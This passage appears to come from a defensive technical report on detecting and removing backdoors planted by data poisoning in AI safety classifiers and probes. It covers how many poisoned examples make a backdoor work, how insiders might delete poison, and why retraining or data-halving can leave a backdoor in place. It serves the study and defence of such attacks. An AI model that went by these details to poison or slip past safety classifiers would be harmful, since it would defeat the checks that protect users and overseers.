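and the exchange passes, even though the probe alone puts the probability of harm at 98%. A system that blocked an exchange whenever either score was high would have caught it, but would also block more harmless exchanges.

The two stages in that design also share training data. If 32 poisoned examples were in the full set, a random quarter of it would contain about eight. It isn't clear whether eight are enough to backdoor a probe. To reduce false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight in training to passages that the probe confidently scores as harmful in exchanges labeled "harmless". The simplest poisoned examples fit that description, so this method may give them extra influence.

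Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores from another constitutional classifier instead of the pipeline's labels. If that classifier had learned from clean data, its high scores for the poisoned examples would have corrected their false labels. If it had learned the backdoor, its scores would have passed the backdoor on to the probe. A developer therefore has to know where the data for both models came from to know whether a probe is independent.

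Different kinds of classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. But they measured this on ordinary jailbreaks, so it is weak evidence that a probe and an external classifier would respond differently to a trigger that both learned from the same poisoned examples.

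An independent classifier needs separately produced training data, as a clean control does, and preferably a different base model. If running it on all traffic costs too much, the developer can send it a random sample of the exchanges that the probe passes. With a 1% sample, the classifier would have a 63% chance of checking at least one of an attacker's 100 requests. In the January 2026 system, sampling at this rate would have increased the second stage's share of traffic from 5.5% to about 6.4%.

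Anthropic's newer self-assessment layer may also be a somewhat independent check, because it doesn't seem to rely on the classifier's training set. But it can't block an answer, and a trigger written as an instruction might influence its assessment as well.

Some evidence supports combining different defences. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning. Defences from one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

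### First steps after a suspected attack

A developer might suspect poisoning after a harmful exchange passes the classifier for no obvious reason, a training set no longer matches its hash, or a data supplier turns out to be untrustworthy. The order of steps suggested here follows from the experiments and isn't an established procedure.

The team should first preserve the evidence by copying the classifier, its threshold, the training and calibration data, the pipeline's logs and the access records, then suspending everyone's permission to change the originals. Someone outside the team should keep the copies, because an insider who hears about the investigation may try to delete the poison.

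The team can keep running the classifier after freezing it. A backdoored classifier still blocks harmful requests from people who don't know the trigger, and removing it would leave the model less protected against everyone. If the team has an older version from before the suspicious data arrived, it can run both and block anything either flags.

Next, the team should run the suspicious text through every saved version of the classifier. If older versions flag it and newer ones pass it, the first version that passes it shows when the backdoor began to work, though the first poisoned examples may have arrived earlier. In Lelle's experiments, 10 poisoned examples had almost no effect and 25 produced a complete backdoor. If an attacker had added 10 in one update and 15 in the next, the version from the first update would have looked clean.

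The team can then look for the trigger in the suspicious text. A program deletes one sentence at a time and scores what remains. If deleting a sentence makes the score rise sharply, that sentence may contain the trigger. The team then adds the sentence to about 100 other harmful texts and tests them on both the suspect classifier and a clean control. The team should also test variations of the sentence.

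The results can help to locate the attack.

| Result | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| The string also works on the clean control | An ordinary jailbreak, or a backdoor in a base model that both classifiers share |
| The string works on the live system but not on the classifier alone | A fault or backdoor in the surrounding code, or in another classifier |
| The string works from one version onwards | Poison in that update, possibly added to poison from earlier ones |
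| The string works, but nothing like it is in the stored data | Someone deleted the poison or changed the weights, or the trigger never appeared in the poisoned examples, as in Huang and colleagues' backdoor attack |

### Searching the data and the traffic

If the team suspects a particular trigger, it can search the training data for the exact string, similar strings and texts on the same subject. It should read the matching examples under both labels. If it finds a poisoned example, it should use the record of origins to find related examples, since some copies may no longer contain the string.

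The team should search the stored traffic for the suspected trigger strings. A match may show who used the backdoor, when they started and what answers they got from the guarded model. Learning this can matter more than repairing the classifier, because retraining doesn't affect answers that someone already has. If there are no matches, the attacker may have been waiting to use the backdoor, or may have used a different trigger.

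To look for other triggers, the team can run a clean control on stored exchanges that the suspect classifier passed. If the control flags 0.05% of traffic, as the January 2026 system did, ten million exchanges would give the team at most about 5,000 to read. Some will be ordinary false positives or missed jailbreaks, so the team should look for a word, topic or account that recurs.

### Retraining from the untouched base model

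After removing the poison, the team has to choose between training the existing classifier further on clean data and starting again from the base model. The existing classifier already works well on ordinary text, which makes further training seem attractive but also means the classifier may keep the backdoor.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied text classifiers with backdoors in their original weights. They poisoned one BERT model while training it on one set of reviews. Before any further training, it classified 86% of a different set correctly. A model that already does the task makes few errors on clean examples, so training on those examples changes it little.

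For a simplified linear classifier, they proved that a LoRA update overcomes the backdoor if its scale s is above

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ measure the greatest effect the original weights and the LoRA update, respectively, can have on an input. ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor, and ρ_eff is the update's support for the correct label minus its response to the trigger. In the BERT and RoBERTa models that Luong and Chen examined, σ_Δ was much smaller than σ_pre, so removing the backdoor required a larger scale than ordinary LoRA training usually reaches.

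They also propose a modified LoRA that strengthens the update and steers it away from the main directions in the original weights. They report that it makes triggers much less effective without reducing accuracy on ordinary text. Full fine-tuning tends to remove more of a backdoor than ordinary LoRA does, but they describe it as only a partial remedy.

Other studies give mixed results on whether later training removes backdoors. Halloran and Bhatt cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors in language models survived later safety training. Training on clean data removed most of Souly and colleagues' 2025 backdoor when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, but it didn't remove the backdoors planted during pretraining in Zhang's 2026 study. Clarke and colleagues found that their German backdoor usually faded in later rounds of full fine-tuning,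 even though the poison was still in the data.

Further training therefore sometimes removes a backdoor, but the team can only confirm this for triggers it knows about. Starting again from an untouched base model removes everything the classifier learned in fine-tuning, including backdoors that nobody has found. This can be quick, as Anthropic's test of rapid response showed. Before retraining, the team should check the base model against its stored hash, and use a different base model if the tests suggest that the backdoor came from the original one.

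Training a new classifier won't help if the poison is still in the data. The team should remove everything from the compromised source, not just the examples that contain the known string. If an insider could have changed any part of the training set, the safest course is to generate a new set from the last approved constitution.

### Why removing half the data can mislead

Removing a random half of the data, retraining and testing the trigger again doesn't work well as a way to locate poison. Similar halving is common for finding faults in software, but a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, and each half of the data may contain enough of them.

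Souly and colleagues' Llama formula gives a rough idea of the problem, though the numbers for a classifier would differ.

| Poisoned examples in a set of 33,000 | Backdoor success with the full set | Backdoor success after removing a random half |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79% | 36% |
| 64 | 86% | 80% |
| 128 | 86% | 86% |

With 128 poisoned examples, the backdoor works equally well whichever half of the data the team removes. The team might wrongly conclude that the data are clean and spend days looking for a fault in the code or the base model. It would have to discard a random 92% of the data to leave only about ten poisoned examples.

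With 32 poisoned examples, removing either half weakens the backdoor. A team that tests only a few texts could mistake this for a repair and deploy a classifier that still passes about a third of the attacker's requests.

A smaller training set can also weaken a backdoor regardless of where the poison is. Clarke and colleagues found that the same share of poisoned data could produce a strong backdoor in a large training set and none in a small one.

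It is better to remove the data one source or one update at a time. If all the poison came from one contractor, removing that contractor's examples should make the trigger stop working, while removing anyone else's should make little difference. If the poison came from two sources, removing either one may only weaken the backdoor. The team should therefore record how far the trigger lowers the classifier's scores, not just whether the text passes. It should also repeat each training run with several seeds.

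### Testing the replacement

Once the team knows the trigger, it can measure the backdoor success rate directly. The new classifier should flag harmful texts about as often with the trigger as without it. If it misses more of them when the trigger is present, some of the poison is probably still in the data. The team should also test variations of the trigger, then repeat the searches for unknown triggers and the ordinary robustness tests.

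Before deployment, the team should recalibrate the threshold on harmless queries that the attacker couldn't have changed. The team should also check every other classifier that used the same data, and retrain any probe that learned from the backdoored classifier's scores.
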